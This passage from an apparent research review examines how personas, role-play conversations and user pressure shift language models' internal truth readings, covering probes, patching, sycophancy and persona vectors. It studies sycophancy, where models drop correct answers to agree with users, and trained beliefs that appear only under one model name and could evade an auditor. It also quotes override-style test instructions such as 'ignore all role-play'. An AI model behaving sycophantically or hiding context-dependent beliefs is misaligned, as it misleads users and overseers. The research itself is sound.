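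The results of Maiya and colleagues conflict with those of *Personascope*. Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as telling the model to ignore all role-play and respond naturally, then used a classifier to check whether the character was still recognisable. Models with a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while character-trained models were the most robust on average. A reader of *Personascope* cited this result as a reason for scepticism and wondered whether model size explained the difference, since Maiya and colleagues used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. That is plausible but untested. The characters also differ, and Voldemort may be easier to maintain under such instructions than a "nonchalant" character.

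*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports Maiya and colleagues' position. A Qwen-2.5 model told to act paranoid kept adding that it was an AI and urging the user to seek help, while fine-tuned versions gave paranoid interpretations by default.

Fine-tuned personas are also harder to undo with contrary evidence, at least after enough training. In the earlier work on in-context personas, Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless facts about Hitler, then filled the context with answers appropriate to an ordinary AI assistant. These answers restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. A score for identity at one moment does not measure this persistence, which is closer to what an auditor would want to know.

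However, a trained character may not appear in every setting. *Character tra​ined models can struggle to generalise* reproduced the classifier results of Maiya and colleagues in ordinary chat, with scores of 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When the same models worked as agents and wrote emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, still well above chance. The classifier had learned from chat replies, which are less formal than emails, so some of the drop may be due to the difference in style.

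A trained belief can be tied to a persona in the same way. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training that model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, even though the claim is false. The model then acted as if it believed the claim only when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3. An auditor who tested it only under that name would find the trained belief but could easily miss that the model drops it under any other name.

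## Conversations that reverse the truth reading without any training

A truth probe can give opposite readings of the same claim at the beginning and end of one conversation. Lampinen and colleagues showed this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B by recording its activations on the same questions after successive turns of a conversation. They never trained the model, so the differences came entirely from the text in its context.

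### Scoring both answers to a question

All the questions had yes-or-no answers. A language model wrote questions on each topic, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct, and the researchers removed unclear cases by hand. Because "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, a probe can't do well just by recognising the word. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic-relevant questions are about the conversation's subject, for example whether the model has qualia (subjective, conscious experiences).

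The researchers filled in "Yes" as the model's reply to each question, then "No", and recorded the activation at that word both times. They trained a logistic probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. Let φ(q, a) be the probe's raw score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. The margin for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

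Suppose a set contains "Do you experience qualia?" and "Do you lack conscious experience?", whose factual answers are "no" and "yes". Before the conversation, the factual answers score 3 and 2, and the other answers both score −1 (invented numbers). Afterwards, the factual answers score −2 and 1, and the others score 1 and 0.

before: (3 + 1) + (2 + 1) = 7

after: (−2 − 1) + (1 − 0) = −2

The margin has turned negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every answer has reversed. Adding the same amount to all the scores would leave the margin unchanged, which is useful because conversations can push the scores of true and false answers in the same direction, as one in the study did.

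### Opposite day

In the first experiment, a user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply follows the rule by denying that it is opposite day. In two more exchanges, the model's replies are that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun.

After the announcement, the probe separated true and false answers to new science questions much less clearly. After the two examples, it scored the false answers higher than the true ones. A direction fitted to questions about ethics also reversed, so a probe that classifies ethical answers correctly in ordinary use can fail during a game. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but with more noise.

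Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had learned which answer the situation called for. They therefore trained another probe on two copies of each generic question, one with no earlier context and one after the opposite-day exchange, and labelled both copies by the real facts. A probe that relied only on the requested answer would get half of this training set wrong. They used the new probe for the main results on conversations.

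### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not taken part in, formatted as if it had written the chatbot's lines. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers included the second conversation because its false claims are less open to dispute than claims about consciousness.

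In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for topic-relevant questions turned negative. The older probe, trained without opposite day, gave similar results. The model's own answers changed along with the readings:

| Questions | No earlier context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
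| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The truth scores for generic facts stayed stable, which rules out the simplest explanation, that a long context disrupts the probe altogether. Schouten and colleagues found that even irrelevant text can move truth scores, but a general disturbance like that should have affected the science questions too.

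The choice of layer makes this contrast look a little cleaner than it is. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe still classified generic questions after the conversation being tested, which favours layers where those questions stay stable. Their results for individual layers largely remove this concern. From around layer 24, where the probe first became reliable, its classification of topic-relevant questions had reversed by the end of each conversation, and the results were fairly similar through the later layers.

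Gemma's initial certainty may also explain why the general facts stayed stable. Before any conversation, it answered 99% of the general questions correctly but only 78% of those about chakras. Asking the chakra questions after the consciousness conversation would help to show whether the topic or the initial certainty matters more.

The smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels, was less reliable than the supervised probe. Of 100 runs, the researchers kept the 70 that classified new generic questions well without a conversation, and even these often did worse than chance on generic questions after a conversation.

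### The role the model is playing

Gemma had not written either conversation, so the result might have depended on giving it words it would never have produced. To check this, the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation as closely as they could and let Gemma write its own replies. The truth reading reversed again on the topic-relevant questions.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's reading swung back and forth as Gemma alternated between the two sides. This is hard to explain if the context steadily persuades the model, because both sides' arguments remain in the context while the reading changes with the speaker.

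The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user reveals that the model is under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its answers. The scripted reply criticises what the chatbot said earlier. This one exchange moved the reading for chakra questions considerably back towards the facts, although the margin did not become positive. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the margin for generic questions. The model still answered 94.8% of those correctly, so a margin can change without a matching change in the answers.

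Stories had much less effect than conversations. In these tests, a user asks for a science fiction story and the model provides one. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation living inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested, but still far less than in the conversations. This suggests that a large change requires the model to argue for a claim, not just have it in its context. But the stories and conversations also differ in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fictional framing.

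Lampinen and colleagues interpret all this as role-play, in which the representations change to suit the role the model is playing. The argument script and the added evaluation fit that view well, but they fit almost as well with a belief that lasts only as long as the role. No experiment in the study distinguishes between the two explanations.

### Steering can reverse as well

The researchers took these readings with the answer already in place, so the readings cannot show what influenced it. To test causation, they fitted another direction on the token just before the answer, where activations predict whether the correct answer is "yes". When they pushed the activations along this direction with no earlier conversation, Gemma said "yes" more often to questions about both topics. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras. After the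 consciousness conversation, the push still made it say "yes" more often.

A developer who tested such an intervention on short prompts could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect later in a conversation. Success in one long conversation would not guarantee success in another. The experiment does not show whether the truth readings themselves influence answers, because it used a different direction at a different token.

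### The same weights with different readings

Each model in the study kept the same weights throughout each conversation. Comparing Gemma's activations on chakra questions in a fresh conversation with those at the end of the long one would have looked like evidence that the model's beliefs had changed, but starting a new conversation would have restored the first reading. Of the possibilities set out at the beginning, the fixed weights rule out a change in stored beliefs and leave some mixture of a temporary state and a change in how the model produces its answers.

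A change in a model's representations is therefore not enough to show that training has changed the model. The versions from before and after training have to process the same text, and more than one context may be needed, because training could change how readily the model takes on a role without changing what it represents on a short prompt.

### Why role-play prompts appear to do so little

Two other experiments that changed only the context seem to disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a role-play prompt barely changes truth probe readings, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that a prompt asserting a false fact usually makes a probe rate the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. These two experiments and the conversation experiment all left the weights unchanged, but they differed in almost every other way.

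| | Role-play prompt | Prompted false fact | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | Errors of the character's era, which the prompt does not argue for | The false fact that the prompt argues for | Claims about the topic under discussion |
| Context | A short description of a character | The most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts | Several exchanges |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements | Multiple-choice answers in chat format | Yes/no answers in chat format, with and without opposite day |
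| Token | End of the statement, in the user's turn | End of the answer, in the model's turn | "Yes" or "No", in the model's turn |
| Measure | Shift relative to matched falsehoods | Share of questions on which both verdicts reverse | Scores of true answers minus scores of false ones |

The difference in measures alone could create some of the disagreement. Suppose a true answer scores 0.53 on the calibrated scale and the false answer scores 0.47. If the first falls by 0.04 and the second rises by 0.04, they end at 0.49 and 0.51. Both verdicts have reversed, but a lift of 0.04 would count as almost no movement in the persona study.

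The averages from Sturgeon and colleagues allow a rough check because they include truths that people of the character's era would have rejected. Before the role-play prompt, the average raw score was about 0.17 for these truths and −1.10 for the falsehoods those people believed. With the prompt, the average fell by about 1.16 for the truths and 0.91 for the falsehoods.

before: 0.17 − (−1.10) = 1.27

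after: (0.17 − 1.16) − (−1.10 − 0.91) = 1.02

The difference shrank by about a fifth but stayed positive. This calculation assumes that all the averages come from layer 30, where the probe works badly on chat-formatted text. The truths and falsehoods are also not opposite answers to the same questions. Still, the calculation suggests that role-play prompts would look weaker than the long conversations even if both studies had reported a margin.

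Context length does not explain these reversals well. Slocum and colleagues reversed the truth reading with a single system prompt, and the opposite day conversation did it in three short exchanges. The story about the civilisation inside the Sun had hardly any effect, although the prompt asked for ten pages. Length may still matter when a conversation builds up a role gradually.

### Token position and the probe's training data

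Sturgeon and colleagues had placed each statement in the user's turn, so Darwin was in effect reading someone else's claim about the aether. They report that the results did not change significantly when they rescored the statements using the method of Slocum and colleagues, who put them in the model's own turn. That counts against placement as the main explanation. But the appendix they cite for this describes the probe's stability under fine-tuning and gives no rescored figures, so the size of the remaining difference is unclear. The check also did not cover the single word "Yes" or "No".

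The best evidence on these choices comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They paired 15 one-line persona prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," with questions on which the persona disagrees with the facts. After each prompt and question, they inserted either the true answer the ordinary assistant had given or the persona's false one. A probe that detects truth should score the true answer higher, even though the persona would never give it.

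On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements and read at their last token had an AUC of 0.607. Training and reading it at the marker that ends a turn raised this to 0.898. Switching to chat-formatted training data made little difference here, but when von Klinski and colleagues also added questions where a system prompt demands the wrong answer, the AUC reached 0.975. Token position and training data can therefore determine whether a probe appears to follow the facts or the persona. The 0.607 figure may not apply directly to the Darwin experiment, because it comes from layer 18, and a similar plain-text probe became reliable in chat format only much deeper in the same model.

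The added questions come with instructions that call for a wrong answer. In one, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, but the probe's training label for "Yes" is still "true". To see why such examples help, von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on sums where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and a wrong answer obeyed it. For instance, when the rule required square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama, all but one of the older probes they tried did worse than chance, and the exception tended to give reversed readings elsewhere. The probe trained on forced wrong answers ranked every pair correctly.

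*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar pattern. Probes trained on one kind of truth mostly worked on others but failed on "expectation-inverted" lying. Training probes on all kinds together largely fixed this failure.

The probe in the chakra experiment had also been trained on examples that set the facts against the requested answer, and it reversed anyway, so a better probe would not necessarily remove the reversal. On the same model, Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on forced wrong answers had an AUC of 0.900 under persona prompts. Its lowest AUC was 0.693, for a Harry Potter wizard. The facts therefore stay readable under a short persona prompt, even in a model whose truth reading can reverse during a conversation. Nobody has tested the probe trained on forced wrong answers on a long conversation, which von Klinski and colleagues leave to future work.

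### What the context asserts

Most of the results fit the explanation that the truth reading reverses only when the context argues for the claim and the model is not too certain of the opposite. The description of Darwin does not mention the aether, and the persona prompts in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* were not allowed to specify the persona's beliefs about the facts being tested. In both cases the underlying facts remained largely readable. By contrast, the prompts about false facts were written to persuade, and the chakra conversation kept making claims about chakras.

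Certainty also affects whether the truth reading reverses, at least for prompted facts. Slocum and colleagues varied plausibility within one experiment and found that the readings for the least plausible claims usually did not reverse. The science facts whose readings stayed stable in the conversations fit the same pattern.

A test by von Klinski and colleagues shows that mentioning a false belief is not enough to reverse their probe's reading. In their prompt, a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and the answer may agree or disagree with her. On Gemma 3 27B, their probe still ranked the correct answer higher almost every time (AUC 0.999), while one older probe ranked it lower (AUC 0.000). The prompt attributes the claim to Nora without endorsing it, much as a story does. But the model has also learned simple arithmetic very well, so the test doesn't show whether the probe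 held up because of the attribution or because of the model's certainty about the answer.

The reversals could also all reflect the answer the model is ready to give. The table of answers supports this, since topic-relevant accuracy collapsed where the margin reversed, while general accuracy held up where the margin did not reverse. Training a probe on opposite day teaches it to ignore one instruction, but the probe could still follow the expected answer when a role determines that answer.

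*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports a related effect in short question-and-answer conversations. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged when the user asked again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions that the model got wrong twice, as if repeating an answer made it look more correct. The score also rose when a wrong answer became right and fell when a right answer became wrong, so it still depended partly on truth or something close to it. On questions kept out of the probe's training, the pattern was clear only in Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B and none from four other models. These results are weak evidence for the idea, but they are a reason to test it on chakras.

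Studies have directly tested the effects of claim plausibility, probe training and token position, each within one kind of context. Comparisons between studies suggest that, for the truth reading to reverse, the context has to argue for the claim and the model has to make the argument in its own voice, but both conditions are conjectures.

### An experiment that could decide

Gemma 3 27B would be a sensible choice of model, since it has shown both stable and reversed readings. Researchers could write pairs of opposite answers about chakras and about Victorian physics, and keep pairs with similar margins at the start. This would remove the difference in certainty. They would then put each pair after contexts of equal length:

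- a description of someone who would accept the false claim, which never states it;
- a document that argues for the claim, with no character for the model to play;
- a conversation in which the model argues for the claim;
- the same conversation, presented as a scene from a novel;
- a conversation in which the model plays the same believer but discusses the other topic.

The same probes would read every case at the end of statements in both the user's and the model's turns, and at "Yes" or "No". Reporting each answer's calibrated score along with the margin would show how far the reading moved across the boundary in a reversal. If the reversal depends on argument, the document should cause it and the description should not. If the model has to speak for the claim, only the conversation about that claim's topic should reverse the reading. A reversal after the description, or after the conversation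 on the other topic, would mean that a role can change the reading of claims nobody has mentioned.

To test whether the probe tracks truth or the expected answer, the researchers could add a final instruction to the conversations that had reversed the reading, telling the model to give the opposite of the answer it would otherwise give. The instruction would take a form absent from the probe's training data. Where the model complied, it would give the factual answer about chakras because of the instruction, not because of the facts. If the probe tracks the expected answer, its margin should become positive again. If the margin stayed negative, that would be evidence that the conversation had temporarily changed what the model represents as true.

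## Sycophancy: whether the correct answer survives agreement with the user

A single sentence from a user can change a model's answer, without the build-up of the chakra conversation. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. When they added a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average.

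Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses simple sums to distinguish it from genuine agreement. If the user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model answers 6, the agreement is genuine. If the user believes the answer is 5 and the model also answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic, provided the model would have got the sum right on its own. The 63.7% figure includes questions the models could not answer correctly anyway, so it overstates sycophancy in this stricter sense.

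Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the user thinks so. Can researchers still read "Canberra" from its activations? The model's answer has at least three possible explanations.

- Suppression: the model still represents Canberra as the answer, but something keeps it out of the reply.
- Overwriting: the user's opinion takes the place of the correct answer for this context, so the model never settles on Canberra.
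- Updating: the model treats the user's statement as evidence, much as it would treat a textbook or a search result.

Updating is compatible with either of the other two, because it explains why the answer changed but not what happened to the old answer. None of the three changes the weights.

### Decoding each layer with the logit lens

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens without the Jacobian: it treats an earlier layer's activation as if it were the final one and converts it into a raw score, or logit, for every token. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Wang and colleagues took the logits of the four answer letters and rescaled them into a decision score:

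DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

If a layer's logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 4 (invented numbers), B scores 1 and D scores (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The results for the two prompts diverged at around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer pulled ahead without the opinion and the user's answer pulled ahead with it. This favours overwriting, because the correct answer never had a strong lead at any layer when the prompt included the opinion.

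The decision score shows which option leads but not by how much, because the leading option always gets a 1. The lens would also miss a correct answer that the model represented in another form or at another token.

### Activation patching

Patching, which Marks and Tegmark used to study truth judgements, can test whether an activation causes the sycophantic answer. Researchers run the model on the question with the user's opinion included, but replace one layer's activation with the one from the plain question. If the correct answer returns, the replaced activation was carrying the user's influence. The reverse swap tests whether an activation from the opinion prompt can produce the user's answer on the plain question. Researchers can also swap activations between two versions of a model.

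On Llama, Wang and colleagues reduced agreement with the user by 36% with the first swap and raised it to 47% with the reverse swap. They made these swaps at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is nearly complete. The swaps therefore mostly replaced one finished answer with another and could not show where the opinion had taken effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched every layer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly until the user gave a wrong opinion. They also added a control in which no one gave an opinion, but the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one changed places. The model's answer then changed from D to B, say, because B was now correct. If Δ is the logit of the original letter minus that of the new one, the effect of a swap is

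recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed)

where "changed" refers to the prompt with the opinion or the switched letters. If Δ is 4 for the plain prompt, −2 for the changed one and 1 after the swap, recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

In Llama 3.1 8B, swaps on the switched-letter prompts had almost no effect until layer 17, where recovery jumped. On the opinion prompts, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reached the last token of the prompt about five layers before the model retrieved an answer.

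Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion to a few early attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Probes on these heads could recover the user's answer but not the correct one. Later heads carried the correct answer unless the user had stated an opinion, in which case they carried the user's answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which the heads that determine the answer copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasion mainly changes which option that is.

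These results also favour overwriting, but only at the last token. When Chen and colleagues disabled a small set of the early heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy on plain questions hardly fell. The model could still find the correct answer once the user's opinion no longer interfered.

### Signs that the correct answer remains

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" gives the model no answer to copy. In this case, Chen and colleagues found that only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the new heads carried the correct answer after the objection, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. But the conversation already contained the model's own first answer, so the heads may have been copying that. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the heads most closely linked to sycophancy in a Gemma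 3 model attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, which contains the user's disagreement.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for suppression more generally. He ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. When he silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, its sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%, so the heads must have been helping the model resist wrong opinions.

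This is good evidence that the model registers users' errors, but weaker evidence about what happens when the model gives in to them. Pandey compared right and wrong opinions, not cases where the model gave in and cases where it didn't. Gemma-2-2B didn't give in most of the time, so much of the error signal could have come from those cases. A signal that the user is wrong also doesn't necessarily contain the right answer.

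Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide more direct evidence. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged Qwen3-32B up to eight times on each question. In one case, after a single "Are you sure?", the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, then answered D. When the model first gave way on questions from two multiple-choice sets, its reasoning still reached the correct answer about half the time. In 84% of all cases with correct reasoning and a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most likely next token just after the reasoning.

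The correct answer clearly survived in these cases, at least in the written reasoning, but not in the other half of the first failures. Li and colleagues also tried regenerating each answer to match the conclusion of the reasoning, but this lowered accuracy on both sets because the reasoning under pressure also contained the user's answer.

### A probe trained without pressure

The most direct test is to train a probe to read the correct answer on ordinary questions, freeze it, and apply it when the model is pressured toward a wrong answer. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) did this with four-option questions, where guessing is 25% accurate. The wrong answer came either from the user or from a "jury" of several sources.

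| Source of the wrong answer | Model did not give way | Frozen probe read the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | 54.5% | 39.8% |
| Jury of named peers | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| Anonymous jury | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Jury presented as tool output | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Accuracy far below chance means the probe consistently read a wrong answer. This could be overwriting, but the probe may simply have read the answer the model was about to give, which would explain why the two columns fall together. The readings come from layer 32, the last one probed, where that answer should be easy to detect. On the ordinary questions used for training, the model's answer would mostly have been correct, so training would have done little to make the probe distinguish the model's answer from the correct one.

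The same ambiguity arose in the game of allies and rivals, where Jayabahu addressed it by training a probe on both kinds of conversation. An equivalent test for sycophancy would include training examples in which the model gives way to the user, labelled with the correct answer, and then evaluate the probe on new questions and new kinds of pressure. The probe would also need to read the earlier layers, before the model has prepared its reply.

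### Treating the user as a source

A model that changes its answer because of what a user says is not always making a mistake. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(statement | answer correct) / P(statement | answer wrong)

Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is 90% sure of its own, so its odds are 9 to 1. If a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds become 9 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 3.9, a probability of about 79%, and the model should keep its answer. If the user is right 95% of the time, the odds become 9 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.47, a probability of about 32%, and the model should switch.

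*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on questions they normally answered correctly, attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. The models followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually gave the source's. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models were just trying to please the user.

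Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose 1,000 weights in each model whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they used fresh examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore share only part of their mechanism.

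Updating does not fully explain why models agree with users. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, users who claimed to be experts had almost the same influence as beginners, with differences of at most 4.4% in any model. A model that weighed testimony sensibly should have trusted the experts more. The models in that study were older and much smaller, which may explain the difference. *BASIL* (2025) still found sycophancy after accounting for the shifts that consistent Bayesian updating would allow.

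Evidence that a model has updated also doesn't show whether it retains its old answer. A person who defers to a doctor may still remember their own diagnosis. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether the models' activations still encoded the original answer.

### How strongly a model leans towards the user

A reasoning model can shift towards the user's answer over many sentences. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four such models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using school science questions that each model usually answered correctly without pressure. Before each question, a scripted user described their uncertainty or a personal connection to the subject, then suggested a wrong answer.

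Duszenko looked for the sentences that committed a model to the user's answer by having the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it. He called the sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, the user, whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, suggested tidal waves as the answer. The model favoured the correct answer until it wrote a sentence that mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion.

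Duszenko measured the lean at the end of each sentence as log(P(correct answer)/P(user's answer)) and trained regressors to predict it from the activations. A small neural network reached an R² of 0.74 on the Llama-based model, explaining 74% of the variation, and 0.48 to 0.58 on the other three models. Linear regressors reached only 0.14 to 0.46, so no single direction explained most of the variation in any model.

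Duszenko tested whether this shift was visible in the text by comparing probes for anchor sentences with a classifier that used only word frequencies. At a lower threshold for what counts as an anchor, the probe was 15.2 percentage points more accurate on the Llama-based model (91.9% against 76.7%). The two were about equal on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the text classifier was 8.7 points better on Falcon. Only the Llama result is strong evidence that the activations contain information beyond word choice. A classifier that used whole sentences might match the probe even on that model, and the tsunami example shows that the shift can be plain to a human reader.

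Duszenko suggests that sycophancy leaves these traces because the model has to suppress the correct answer, but the experiments do not test this. The activations help determine the probabilities that define the lean, so they should predict the lean whether the model suppresses the correct answer or overwrites it.

### Detecting sycophancy is different from detecting a retained belief

A probe can detect sycophancy without showing that the model still represents the correct answer. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely separated sycophantic answers from honest ones in Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe also trained on sycophantic answers did well. It may have found a broader truth direction, as the paper proposes, but it could also have learned signs of deference.

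The failure of the ordinary probes also does not show that the model believed its sycophantic answers. Probes trained on four kinds of ordinary truth reached 0.74 on the base model and 0.62 on the chat model, so post-training seems to make the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods.

A model can also represent sycophancy without acting on it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on preference data that would normally make them sycophantic, but added a penalty for relying on the concept of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, yet a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept. So an auditor who finds a sycophancy direction still has to test whether it affects the model's answers.

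### Opinions without a correct answer

If a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, researchers can check whether its internal representations still encode the correct answer, Canberra. If a user insists that a film is a masterpiece and the model comes to agree, there may be no correct answer for a probe to find. The model may have had a different preference before the user spoke, or none at all. Detecting opinion sycophancy is therefore closer to detecting values, which also can't be checked against correct answers.

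Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each conversation, the user pushed back after the assistant had either corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on a strongly held view. They trained probes to separate replies that gave in from replies that held firm, then tested each probe on both kinds of conversation.

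| Model | Probe trained on | AUC on factual sycophancy | AUC on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and badly in Llama. Steering gave a similar result. In Gemma, the factual and opinion directions had a cosine of 0.84, and adding either one to the activations strongly changed both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by 19. A monitor built from factual examples could therefore catch most opinion sycophancy in one model but miss much of it in another.

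These probes read the last token of the reply, after the model had already agreed or refused, so they detect whether the model gave way, not whether it still holds a view it didn't express. A different language model wrote the assistant's first reply, so Gemma or Llama would not necessarily have taken the same neutral position. To test whether a stance survives agreement with the user, researchers would first have to establish what the model prefers when no user has expressed a view, and check that this preference holds across different wordings.

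The evidence for suppressed facts may not carry over to opinions. Pandey found that agreeing with opinions involved many of the same attention heads as factual sycophancy, but the directions representing the two behaviors were almost perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.14. Silencing the heads had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with flattering feedback or with excessive validation of users' moral views. Even if a model's activations encode a factual error while it agrees with the user, they may contain no comparable signal when it adopts the user's values.

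## Directions that track the active character, and what emergent misalignment changes

Researchers can study traits such as malice or flattery by measuring which character a model is speaking as. This doesn't require an answer key, only examples of a model showing the trait and examples of it not doing so.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the direction for a trait. A researcher supplies the trait's name, such as "evil", and a short description. Software then generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and records the model's activations as it answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

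v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The calculation is the same as for a difference-of-means truth direction, but the labels describe behaviour instead of truth. Anthropic tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Adding the evil vector to a model's activations made it talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. Activity along a vector also rose before the model began a reply that showed the trait.

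To find out how fine-tuning has changed a model's character, researchers can run both versions on the same prompts and measure the movement along the vector:

shift = (mean activation after − mean activation before) · v / ‖v‖

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which builds on this work, describes a strong correlation between the shift and how much of the trait the trained model shows. The shift can reveal changes that one would not expect from the training data. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems increased all three traits.

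Researchers can also use the vectors to control a trait. When Anthropic subtracted a vector from a trained model's activations, the trait weakened, but so did the model's general ability. Adding the vector during training worked better, limiting the trait with little loss of general ability. Because the added vector already shifted the activations towards the trait, the model could fit the training data with less change to its weights in that direction.

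### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector tracks one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how close a model is to its default character, the Assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to collect 1,200 answers. Another model checked whether each answer expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the answers that did to get vectors for the roles.

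They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. Between any two models, the roles' positions on it had a correlation above 0.92. The default Assistant was very close to one end, only 3% of the full range from the edge, but it was nowhere near the edge on any of the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

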